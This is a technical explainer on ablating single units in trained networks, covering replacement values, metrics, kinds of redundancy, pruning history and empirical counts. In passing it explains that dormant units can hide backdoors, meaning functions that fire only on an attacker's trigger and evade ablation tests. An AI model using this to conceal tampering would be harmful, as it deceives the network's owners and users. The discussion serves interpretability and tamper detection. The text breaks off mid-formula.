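# Redundant neurons in trained networks: what removing one unit shows, and how spare units can hide tampering

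## What a unit is, how it is removed and how the effect is scored

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets by repeated correction on examples. Its smallest working parts are units, or neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives and passes the result on. In many trained networks, a researcher can switch off most units individually with little effect on what the network does. Engineers have used this fact since the late 1980s to make networks smaller. It also matters to people who study how networks arrive at their outputs and to people who worry about tampering, since a part that does nothing on normal inputs could in principle hold something the network's owner does not know about.

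Whether a unit counts as redundant depends on both the unit and the test. The experimenter chooses what to put in the unit's place, what to measure afterwards, and which inputs to use. Changing any of these choices can change the same unit's classification from unnecessary to necessary.

### Layers, units and weights

Networks arrange their units in layers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, computes each feature map, a grid of numbers, by applying the same small set of weights to every part of the image. Here, each feature map counts as one unit.

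A unit has read weights, through which it takes its input, and write weights, through which it affects later layers. If unit j has activation z_j, and its write weights form a list of numbers (a vector) w_j, then the output of the layer is

o = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this decomposition to study single units in language models. Ablating unit j means fixing z_j at a chosen value, usually zero, which deletes its term from the sum. The other terms of that layer do not change, but later layers receive a different input and may respond in ways the equation does not show.

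Current language models are transformers. They keep a running vector for every word or word-piece of the text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The rest comes from a block of units, and in most current models these units are gated. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of its input, puts one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the two:

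z = g(a · x) × (u · x).

It therefore has two sets of read weights, a and u, and one set of write weights. The gate also affects how inactive units are identified. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its sum is negative, so an experimenter can call it dead if it was zero on every input tested. A gated unit's output can be positive or negative and is hardly ever exactly zero, so the experimenter has to choose how close to zero counts as inactive.

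A backdoor is a hidden function that someone has deliberately put into a network and that acts only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. The ordinary inputs people normally test the network on do not contain it.

### A network with four units

A network small enough to check by hand shows most of what can happen when a unit goes. It has three inputs. Two of them, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. The third, x3, is 0 on all ordinary inputs. There are four units:

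- A = ReLU(x1)
- B = ReLU(x2)
- C = ReLU(x2)
- D = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

The output is y = 2A − B − C + 5D, and the answer is "yes" if y exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. With x3 at 0, there are four ordinary inputs.

| x1 | x2 | A | B | C | D | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

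So the network gives "yes" when x1 is on and x2 is off, and "no" in every other case.

Setting A to zero makes y equal to −B − C, which is never positive. The single "yes" becomes a "no", so one of the four answers changes. The output also falls from 0 to −2 when x1 and x2 are both 1, but the answer there stays "no".

Setting B to zero instead raises y by 1 on the two inputs where x2 is 1, from −2 to −1 on one and from 0 to 1 on the other. No answer changes, because neither new value exceeds the threshold of 1, though the second is exactly at it. C has the same weights as B, so removing C alone has the same result.

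D outputs zero on all of these inputs, because x1 + x2 − 3 is at most −1 and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Removing D therefore changes neither the answers nor y, even though its write weight of 5 is the largest of the four. That weight could affect y if someone changed D's read weights, for instance by giving D a weight on x3, which none of the four units uses.

B, C and D are all dormant units on the test "does any answer change?", because ablating any one of them changes the outputs barely or not at all. D is also dead, because its activation is zero on every input tested.

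### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is the most common replacement value and the easiest to use, but there is no special reason to treat it as equivalent to the unit being absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, since nothing in training makes it a component's neutral state. If a unit's activation is normally between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the unit's information about the current input and also sends later layers a value outside the range they normally receive from it.

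Researchers have proposed several other values:

- *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average activation over some set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the activation the unit had on another input, drawn at random.
- *Counterfactual ablation* also borrows from another input, but a carefully matched one, for example the same sentence with different names in it.
- *Peak ablation* uses the value the unit takes most often. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, introduced it on the hypothesis that a unit has a default value from which it departs when its input contains something relevant.
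- *Optimal ablation* searches for the constant that does the least damage.

The last of these comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Li and Janson argue that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It can delete information about the present input that later layers needed, and only this kind of harm shows whether the network needed the unit. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed value may make the network treat one input as if it were another, or it may conflict with the information from the remaining components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

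Unit B in the small network shows the effect of spoofing alone. Replacing B's value with 0 changes no answers. Replacing it with 0.5, its mean over the four inputs, gives y = 1.5 on the one "yes" input, which is still a "yes". B is therefore dormant under both zero and mean ablation, but resampling sometimes makes it look necessary. If the replacement value comes from an input where x2 was 1, y on the "yes" input becomes 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and the answer flips to "no". The network has lost no information, because C still supplies x2 correctly. The answer flips because B is at 1 while C is at 0, a combination that cannot occur in the intact network.

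A is different because it is the only unit that passes x1 on. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ only in x1 but need different answers. Replacing A with any constant makes the network give both inputs the same answer, so the deletion of A's information causes at least one error.

In real models, spoofing can account for a large share of the measured effect. Li and Janson compared methods in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated whole attention heads and whole blocks of units, and measured how far the output moved. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage done by zero, 33.0% of that done by the mean and 17.7% of that done by a resampled value. On this task, most of the importance measured by the older methods was therefore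 a side effect of a poorly chosen replacement value. The percentages need not carry over to single units, which are smaller than these components, or to other tasks. The direction of the error does carry over, because a constant chosen to minimise the damage cannot do more damage than another value that ignores the input.

If zero ablation leaves the outputs unchanged, a constant can replace the unit without harm, so the network did not need the unit's information on those inputs as long as everything else stayed in place. A large effect under zero ablation proves much less, because it may come from deletion or spoofing. Counting dormant units by setting them to zero is therefore more likely to miss some than to include too many.

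The practical effect of the choice depends on where the activations normally lie. Pochinkov and colleagues removed randomly chosen elements of the attention heads' output from four models, in steps of 10%. The accuracies below were measured with half of the elements removed.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
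| Mistral 7B (text) | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Peak, mean and zero ablation give similar results, presumably because most of these elements have activations centred on zero, which makes the three replacement values nearly equal. Resampling does far worse in the text models, but its replacement activations came from harsh inputs, namely strings of random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. No method is best throughout. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peak ablation was best with half the elements removed (52.6% accuracy against 48.7% for zero ablation), but did worse than zero ablation with 90% removed (6.4% against 11.2%).

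*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) illustrates the point about centring more clearly. Its experiment took the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule, replaced their activations with zero or with a mean, and correlated the two sets of accuracy losses. The correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. But the mean was a single average over all units in all layers, and in the five models with near-perfect agreement it was around 0.0001 or less. The two replacements were therefore practically the same in those models, so their agreement is little evidence about whether the method matters. GPT-2 is the real test because its mean activations often differ clearly from zero, and the two methods gave different results there.

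Other comparisons have given mixed results. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B had 49 times as large an effect on their own kind of task as on another kind under counterfactual ablation, but only 10 times as large under mean ablation and 12 times under zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found mean ablation less steady than zero ablation in reward models, which are networks that score other models' answers, and settled on zero. Ahmad and colleagues suggest treating zero, mean and resampled values as different doses of one intervention. No standard has emerged, so anyone who claims that a unit is unnecessary should report the replacement value used.

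### What to measure

The crudest measure is the number of answers that change. It captures something a user would notice but ignores smaller effects. Removing B, for example, shifts y on half the inputs but scores zero because no answer changes.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can stay the same even when many answers change. Suppose a network is right on 90% of its inputs, and removing a unit spoils 2% of all answers but corrects another 2%. Accuracy stays at 90%, although 4% of the answers are different. Counting changed answers detects this because it compares the damaged network with the original network rather than with the correct labels. Li and Janson prefer the original network's output as the reference, since the aim is to explain the network as it is, errors included. That also seems the better choice for studying redundancy, because a unit whose removal changes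 4% of the answers is hardly idle.

Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. Most networks that classify or predict text give a probability to each possible answer, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. The loss rises whenever that probability falls, even if the network's answer stays the same.

KL divergence applies the same fineness to the comparison with the network's earlier self. If the intact network gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the ablated network gives them q₁, q₂, …, then

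KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an intact model gives the next word a 90% chance of being "John" and a 10% chance of being "Mary", and the ablation changes these to 60% and 40%. "John" is still the more likely word, but the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses KL divergence to measure how much an ablation has damaged a language model before examining what kind of errors follow.

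Scoring the small network this way requires probabilities. The standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, shifted so that y = 1 corresponds to 50%, can convert y into a probability of "yes". Setting each unit's output to zero in turn and averaging over the four inputs then gives the following scores.

| Unit removed | Inputs on which y changes | Answers changed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
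| A | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.18 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.04 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

B and D score the same when the measure is the number of changed answers, but KL divergence shows a small effect for B and none for D. A study that counts dormant units by accuracy will therefore tend to report more of them than one that requires near-zero divergence, even on the same network, and both studies can be correct. Any of the finer measures also requires researchers to choose a threshold for "barely changes", because the mathematics does not set one.

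### Which inputs to average over

An ablation score is nearly always the effect of removing a unit averaged over a test set, so inputs that appear more often count for more. A small average can come from a small effect on every input or a very large effect on a few, and the score alone does not show which.

When the four inputs are equally common, removing unit A lowers accuracy by 25 points. If instead the input (1, 0), the only one with the answer "yes", comes up once in a thousand times, removing A lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. A would then count as dormant by most standards, even though the network can't answer "yes" without it. When accuracy is scored separately for each class, removing A lowers it from 100% to 0% on the "yes" cases and doesn't change it on the "no" cases.

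*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews experiments that silenced units one by one in trained image classifiers. Silencing most units had little effect on overall accuracy, and units that responded strongly to one class of image were no more likely to matter than units with no clear preference. Later researchers rescored such ablations by the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. By this measure, selectivity and importance were weakly related (a correlation of about −0.22). Some highly selective units were critical for single classes, though many others were still unimportant. Overall accuracy can hide such effects because, in a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit whose removal wiped out one class entirely would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

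Results are similar for larger parts of language models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their importance to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation reduced performance by 40.6% on GSM8K, 60.2% on arithmetic and only 1.0% on a set of general tasks. With mean ablation, the drops were 36.3%, 55.4% and 1.0%. Testing only the general tasks would have made these heads look redundant. The choice of inputs changed the measured drop by dozens of points, while the choice between zero and mean ablation changed it by four or five points on GSM8K and arithmetic.

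Reporting effects by class or by task, or reporting the largest effect found alongside the average, makes large but rare effects easier to see. More test data of the same sort does not help much, because rare cases make up about the same share of a larger sample. All of these measures still miss effects, however large, on inputs that nobody thought to include in the test set.

### The origin of the method, and a shortcut

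Unit removal began as a way to trim networks. Designers cannot calculate in advance how many units a problem requires, and in the late 1980s they had to wait a long time to find out that a network was too small to learn. Sietsma and Dow, in *Neural Net Pruning* (1988), proposed starting with more units than necessary and removing some after training. A person inspected the trained network to decide which units to remove. For example, a unit whose output was the same for every training example took no part in the solution. The designer could remove it and adjust the next layer's thresholds to make up for the missing constant, which is effectively mean ablation.

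In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky replaced inspection of units with a score. They first considered judging a unit by its outgoing weights, but gave three reasons why this fails: the effects of large weights may cancel, the units that receive them may already be near their maximum, or the unit's activity may hardly vary, so that a constant could replace it. In one of their simulations, the answer depended only on the first input. The second input was merely correlated with the answer, yet it ended up with a weight of 1.23, against 3.15 for the first, and removing it made almost no difference. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, make the same complaint about modern studies that infer a unit's role from the images that excite it most, because an appealing picture of a unit is no evidence that the network depends on it.

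What one wants to know, Mozer and Smolensky wrote, is how well the network does with the unit and without it. They defined the relevance of a unit as

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit,

with the error taken over the training set. A network with n units requires n separate runs through the data, one for each removal. That was expensive for their machines, and it still adds up. Llama-3-8B has more than 450,000 units in its feed-forward blocks.

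Their shortcut was to imagine a dial on each unit. Multiply the unit's activation by a number α before it reaches the next layer. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone. Relevance is then the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. If the error changes along a roughly straight line between these two points, one only needs the slope at α = 1, where the network is intact, and can extend the line to zero. That makes the estimate

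relevance ≈ −(slope of the error with respect to α, at α = 1).

Backpropagation, which is used in training to calculate how the error depends on each weight, can also calculate the slopes for all the units in one run through the data, without adjusting any unit.

The error measure must be chosen with care, however. Networks of the time were trained on the squared difference between output and target, and the slope of a square shrinks to zero as the difference does, so every unit in a well-trained network would look irrelevant. Mozer and Smolensky therefore used the plain difference, and compared the two measures on one problem. The network had four inputs and had to respond when the first two were on or when all four were off. One hidden unit came to handle the first case, the rule, and another the second, an exception consisting of a single input pattern out of sixteen. Over 100 runs, the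 plain difference gave the rule unit an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. The squared error reversed the order, with 0.029 and 0.033, because the network learned the exception last and most of the remaining error lay there. By the plain difference, the exception unit was the one to trim. Removing it would leave a simpler network that is right on fifteen of the sixteen patterns and always wrong on the other, which was acceptable to Mozer and Smolensky, who wanted a network they could describe by a rule.

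The slope at α = 1 is also zero whenever the reference is the network's own earlier output. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when α = 1, so the curve is flat there for every unit and its slope gives no information about the unit's effect. Counting changed answers has the same problem. In the four-unit network, the answer stays "yes" as A is turned down from α = 1, then changes abruptly at α = 0.5, and the slope at α = 1 does not predict this change. One remedy is to use the curvature as well. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes such a method for single weights, "optimal brain damage", which estimates the increase in error from deleting a weight as half the weight's square times the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight.

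Slope and curvature both describe the effect of small changes to the intact network, but complete removal may be a much larger change. Reed and Marks compared the curvature estimates with the results of deletion in a small network. Low estimates were reasonably good predictors at first. After part of the network had been pruned, the match became worse, and deleting some weights with low estimates did more harm than deleting weights with higher ones.

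*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) contains figures that allow a similar check on a language model. The experiment turned down a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small in steps of one quarter, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and recorded the margin by which the model preferred the right name. The first step lowered the margin from 2.583 to 2.502. At that rate, full removal would lower it by 0.324, but the actual drop was 0.226, so the linear estimate overstated the damage by more than 40%. An error of that size is tolerable for ranking thousands of units and choosing which to test, but establishing that a particular unit is unnecessary still requires removing it.

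## The different ways in which a unit can be unnecessary

Removing a unit shows whether the outputs change, but if they don't, it doesn't show why. A unit can be unnecessary in four ways, and what an engineer can safely do next depends on which one applies. In the table, z_j is the activation of unit j and w_j its write weights, as before.

| Case | Condition, on the inputs tested | Effect of setting the unit to zero |
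|---|---|---|
| Dead unit | z_j = 0 on every input | None |
| Ignored unit | z_j varies, but z_j w_j is close to zero or later layers discard it | Little or none |
| Linearly dependent unit | z_j = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …, a sum over other units in its layer, with the same constants c for every input | Anything from none to severe, until someone adjusts the other write weights |
| Unit with a backup | Ablating j does little while the backup works, and much more when the backup is ablated too | Little or none |

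The cases overlap. A dead unit is also linearly dependent, with every c equal to zero, and a backup unit can look dead while the unit it backs up is working.

### Silent units and ignored units

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, call a unit dead if it never activates on a large and varied collection of text. Such a unit might still activate on text outside that collection. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a stronger condition, calling a unit "stably inactive" if no input in a specified domain can activate it. Deleting such a unit does not change the network's outputs for any input in that domain.

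Unit D in the four-unit network meets the stronger condition as long as x1 and x2 stay between 0 and 1, since D = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) and x1 + x2 − 3 never exceeds −1 in that range. If the inputs could go up to 2, D would equal 1 at x1 = x2 = 2. The output, y = 2A − B − C + 5D, would then be 4 − 2 − 2 + 5 = 5, a "yes", whereas without D it would be 0, a "no".

A unit with a constant nonzero output is nearly as easy to remove. Setting it to zero may harm the network, but the adjustment Sietsma and Dow made to the next layer compensates exactly.

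An ignored unit is active, and its activity may look meaningful, but it does not affect the output. The simplest reason is a write weight of zero. If the weight is only close to zero, the size of the activation matters too, because 0.01 times an activation of 200 is 2. Later layers can also discard the signal of a unit with large write weights. Suppose the unit adds 0.8 to the sum inside a later ReLU unit, and the other terms of that sum come to −3. The later unit outputs zero because the sum is negative with or without the 0.8.

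Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found many units that may be of this kind in Pythia 70M, a small language model. They tested how well each unit's activation, compared with a threshold, could distinguish German text from English. At some point in training, 229 units scored at least 0.85 on this test, where 1 is perfect. They then ablated each of these units separately at a series of checkpoints. Removing most of them had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted either language, so a unit can track the language without the predictions depending on that unit. Later layers may still have used some of these units, because others carrying similar information may have made up for the loss of any one.

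### Units that others can reproduce

The contribution of a linearly dependent unit to its layer's output is z_j w_j. Replacing z_j with the weighted sum from the table gives

z_j w_j = c₁z₁w_j + c₂z₂w_j + …

Every term on the right belongs to a unit that stays. An engineer can therefore delete unit j and change each remaining write weight from w_k to w_k + c_k w_j, and the layer's output will be exactly the same.

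Units B and C are the simplest case. They have the same read weights, so C equals B on every possible input, including untested ones. Deleting C alone changes y to 2A − B + 5D, which is too high by 1 whenever x2 is 1. Doubling B's write weight from −1 to −2 gives y = 2A − 2B + 5D, which restores the function exactly on every input.

Other dependences hold only on the tested inputs. Suppose the network also had a unit E = ReLU(x1 + x2). When x1 and x2 are both 0 or 1, E equals A + B, so an engineer could delete E and adjust the write weights of A and B to compensate. But at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, E is 0 while A + B is 1, so the repaired network would differ from the original.

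*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) considers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, whose outputs follow an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. In these networks, the weights and biases alone determine whether any unit is unnecessary on all inputs. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute the same function if and only if some unit has all-zero read weights or all-zero write weights, or two units have read weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other.

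In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) start from activations instead. They record the activations of every unit in a layer across a test set and calculate the rank of the resulting table, which is the largest number of units none of which is a weighted sum of the rest. They call the units beyond that number linearly dependent, or "redundant". On the four ordinary inputs, A has the activations 0, 1, 0, 1, while B and C both have 0, 0, 1, 1, and D has only zeros. The rank is 2, so two of the four units are redundant. One is D and the other can be either B or C, because the rank gives the number of spare units but does not always identify them. In trained networks, they accept an approximate fit that leaves 5% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

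They contrast redundant units with "prunable" ones, which an experimenter can delete without significantly changing the output and without repairing anything. Prunable units are dormant, whether dead, ignored or backed up.

To prove that a unit can have either property without the other, Casper and colleagues take a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and write weights θ. They double the number of units in three ways that leave the output unchanged. The table shows all three for unit A, whose write weight is 2, with the arbitrary number b set to 100.

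| Units in the doubled layer | Write weights | Weights for unit A | Are the added units dormant? | Are they linearly dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and a copy of u | [θ, 0] | 2 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| u and unrelated units v | [θ, 0] | 2 and 0 | Yes | No |
| u and a copy of u | ½[θ + b, θ − b] | 51 and −49 | No | Yes |

With weights of 51 and −49, the two copies of A together contribute 51 − 49 = 2 whenever x1 is 1, exactly as A did. Deleting the copy with weight −49 raises y from 2 to 51 on the input (1, 0). On (1, 1), it raises y from 0 to 49, turning a correct "no" into a "yes". Deleting the copy with weight 51 lowers y to −49 on (1, 0), which removes the only "yes". Casper and colleagues give the change from deleting the second copy as ½(b − θ)u, which here is ½(100 − 2) × 1 = 49. Increasing b can make this change arbitrarily large.

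Either copy is still unnecessary, because the other can do the work of both if its write weight is set to 2. Ablating units one at a time would rank these two copies as the most important units in the network and would not show that one is spare.

The constructions prove that such networks can exist but don't show that training produces them. Casper and colleagues did find both kinds of unit in trained networks, and the proportions varied with the type of network.

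A network with no spare units can still be larger than its task requires. Casper and colleagues describe data in which the correct answer equals both the first component of the input and the parity of the other N components (whether the number of ones among them is odd or even). A single unit that reads the first component is enough. A network that works out the parity with a separate unit for every possible pattern has 2^N units, or 1,024 when N is 10, and none of them is spare because each is the only unit that handles its pattern.

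### Units with a backup

Removing a linearly dependent unit may require adjusting the remaining weights, whereas if a unit has a backup, the rest of the network compensates for its loss with the existing weights. For example, a network could have a unit P = ReLU(x1), a unit Q = ReLU(x1 − P) in the next layer, and the output P + Q, where x1 is 0 or 1. While P works, Q is always zero, so deleting Q alone doesn't change the output. Setting P to zero makes Q equal to x1, which also leaves the output unchanged. Deleting both units makes the output zero on every input.

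Unit Q meets the definition of a dead unit on ordinary runs, but unit P is dispensable only because Q is there. Anyone who deletes all the dead units and then deletes P, relying on an earlier finding that it was dormant, will break the network.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates such cases to a philosophical problem about causes. A component P preempts another component Q when Q would produce the effect but plays no part in it while P is working. In overdetermination, several causes act together and each is sufficient by itself, as when two active units both push an answer far past its threshold. Preemption is easier to discover, because an experimenter can ablate one component and look for others that begin to affect the output. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, so the experimenter may have to search through sets of components.

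### Removing one unit and removing many

Finding that each of a hundred units is removable on its own therefore does not establish that all hundred can be removed together. Units B and C are an example when the measure is the number of changed answers. Deleting either one changes none of the four answers. Deleting both makes y equal to 2A + 5D, which is 2 on the input (1, 1), so the answer there changes from "no" to "yes". B and C are individually removable but not jointly removable, meaning that ablating both changes the outputs by more than the chosen threshold.

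A unit can also be unnecessary without having a duplicate or backup, if its contribution is too small to change the result. Suppose an output lies 0.5 above its threshold and 1,000 units each contribute 0.001 to it. Removing any one of them leaves the output above the threshold, but removing all of them moves it to 0.5 below.

A set of units can also be removable together when none of them is removable alone. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which three components carry the values x2, x1 and x1. The output is their exclusive or, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Deleting any single component changes the function, but deleting both copies of x1 does not. The same can happen with two ordinary units that have write weights of 50 and −50 but are otherwise identical, which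 is the balanced pair of Casper and colleagues with θ = 0. The number of individually removable units can therefore be higher or lower than the number that can be removed together.

Trying every set of units would find the largest removable set with certainty, but n units have 2^n subsets, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. A faster method goes through the units one by one and deletes each one whose removal does no harm at that point, but the result can depend on the order. Suppose a network fails only if P and at least one of Q, R and S are missing. The method deletes three units if it starts with Q, R and S, but only one if it starts with P, because Q, R and S must then all stay.

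In this example, the units that stay must include at least one from each pair. Finding the smallest set that includes a member of every group is called the minimum hitting set problem, and it is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Hadad and colleagues prove that finding the smallest working part of a network is a minimum hitting set problem if adding units to a working part never breaks it. Pairs of units that cancel each other violate this condition.

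Casper and colleagues likewise say it is NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete problems) to find the largest set of units whose removal preserves a given share of the answers. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse many versions of the search for a small set of units that reproduces a network's output alone. Many versions are NP-hard, even for shallow networks, and several kinds of approximate solution are also intractable to find.

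These results concern the worst case. In practice, modern solvers often handle hitting set problems well, and Hadad and colleagues used one on small image networks. Casper and colleagues instead ablated random sets of units, which measures how much a network can typically lose rather than the most it could lose if the units were well chosen.

Even finding duplicate units becomes hard once near-duplicates count. In the tanh networks that Farrugia-Roberts studied, sorting the units by their read weights quickly finds all exact duplicates. But suppose three units have read weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an engineer may move each weight by up to 0.05. The middle unit can merge with either neighbour, but not with both. With many units and several weights each, each choice can limit the others, and Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a given amount of compression is possible this way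 is NP-complete.

### A unit for a rare language

The hardest case for these definitions is a unit that is silent on every test input but useful on a rare, legitimate one. Among the 229 German-detecting units in Pythia 70M, Quirke and colleagues found one that raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10% when they fixed its activation at its average on English text. The loss roughly doubled on short German phrases that they had selected for their dependence on the unit.

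A researcher with only English test data would probably see little effect from the same ablation and call the unit dormant, which would be correct by the definition. Adding a little German to the test data would hardly help, because so few inputs would barely change the average effect.

Units that are rarely active can still be strong. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) reports that units specific to one or two languages tend to produce large outputs when they activate, and that pruning disturbs their pattern of activity. Tests based on how much activations vary can miss rarely active units. A unit that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a unit that is 1 half of the time. An approximation that is allowed to leave 5% of the variance unexplained can therefore easily lose the rare unit.

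Tropeano and Ruotsalo (2025) found in *As easy as PIE* that pruning language models mainly harmed a particular subset of inputs, whether or not these belonged to rare classes, and that average accuracy concealed the harm.

Testing on more inputs can only shorten the list of dead units, because a single activation removes a unit from it. In an experiment on factual questions, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive units stayed inactive across all the examples.

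Small changes to the test inputs can also make a unit necessary. Hadad and colleagues reduced networks for recognising handwritten digits to the units that seemed necessary on sampled images. Only 19.2% of the reduced networks stayed close to the original throughout a small region around those images. Requiring a proof of agreement for the whole region raised the average number of units kept from 13 to about 16.

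*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) compares a test set with all possible inputs, though it removes parts of the input rather than units. Its digit classifier receives an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the classifier's predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but preserving them on all 4.3 billion combinations required fifteen. Most of these combinations probably look nothing like a digit, so the stricter standard may keep blocks that users don't need. The right standard depends on what inputs the network will receive in use. If someone may choose inputs to cause trouble, it is unsafe to leave out the unusual combinations.

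Ablation could produce no change for unit D, for the German unit on an English test set, and for a unit that responds only to an attacker's trigger. A quick look at the weights does not distinguish them either, since all three can have substantial read and write weights. "Dormant" describes a unit's behavior on the inputs tested. It does not mean that the unit is useless, and it is not evidence of tampering.

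## How many units can be removed without effect

Researchers have found layers that can lose a fifth, half or 95% of their units, and other layers in which every unit was active. These results are compatible because the networks and tests differed, and some experimenters removed something other than units. Most of the figures date from before 2025 and concern superseded networks such as AlexNet, BERT and the OPT models. They are still useful because the choices that affected them would also affect a count on a current model.

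### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units one at a time from a small network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units. The intact network recognised 94.6% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To remove a unit, they set its read weights to zero, which also fixed its activation at zero because the network had no biases.

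Removing the most important unit of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Other removals lowered it by 25.4, 14.6 and 11.6 points. Removing one unit changed accuracy by only 1.4 points, and removing any of three others had a similarly small effect, so 4 of the 20 units were close to dispensable. The read weights of those four had hardly moved from their random starting values. Across 20 further networks, removing a unit generally hurt accuracy more if its read weights had changed more during training. Meyes and colleagues also found that removing two units together could lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses, so the four might not be dispensable all at once.

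Larger networks have more spare units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied a digit classifier, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set more and more units to zero in random order, recording the accuracy as they went, and repeated this with ten different orders. They removed units from all the hidden layers of the digit classifier, but only from the last three layers of the other two networks.

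The result is a curve that starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. Morcos and colleagues summarized each curve by the area under it, which is the integral of a(f) from f = 0 to f = 1, where a(f) is the accuracy after removing a fraction f of the units. This area is a sensible measure of robustness, but it doesn't give the fraction of units that can be removed without effect. Suppose one ten-class network stays at 90% accuracy until half its units are removed, then drops at once to 10%, which is chance. Another declines in a straight line from 90% to 10%. Both areas are 0.5, even though the first network can lose half its units without losing accuracy and the second can't lose any.

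The areas do show that a network's layout does not fix the share of units that can be removed. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images relative to their training images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area and the test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914. Networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels also lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels.

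Morcos and colleagues then asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

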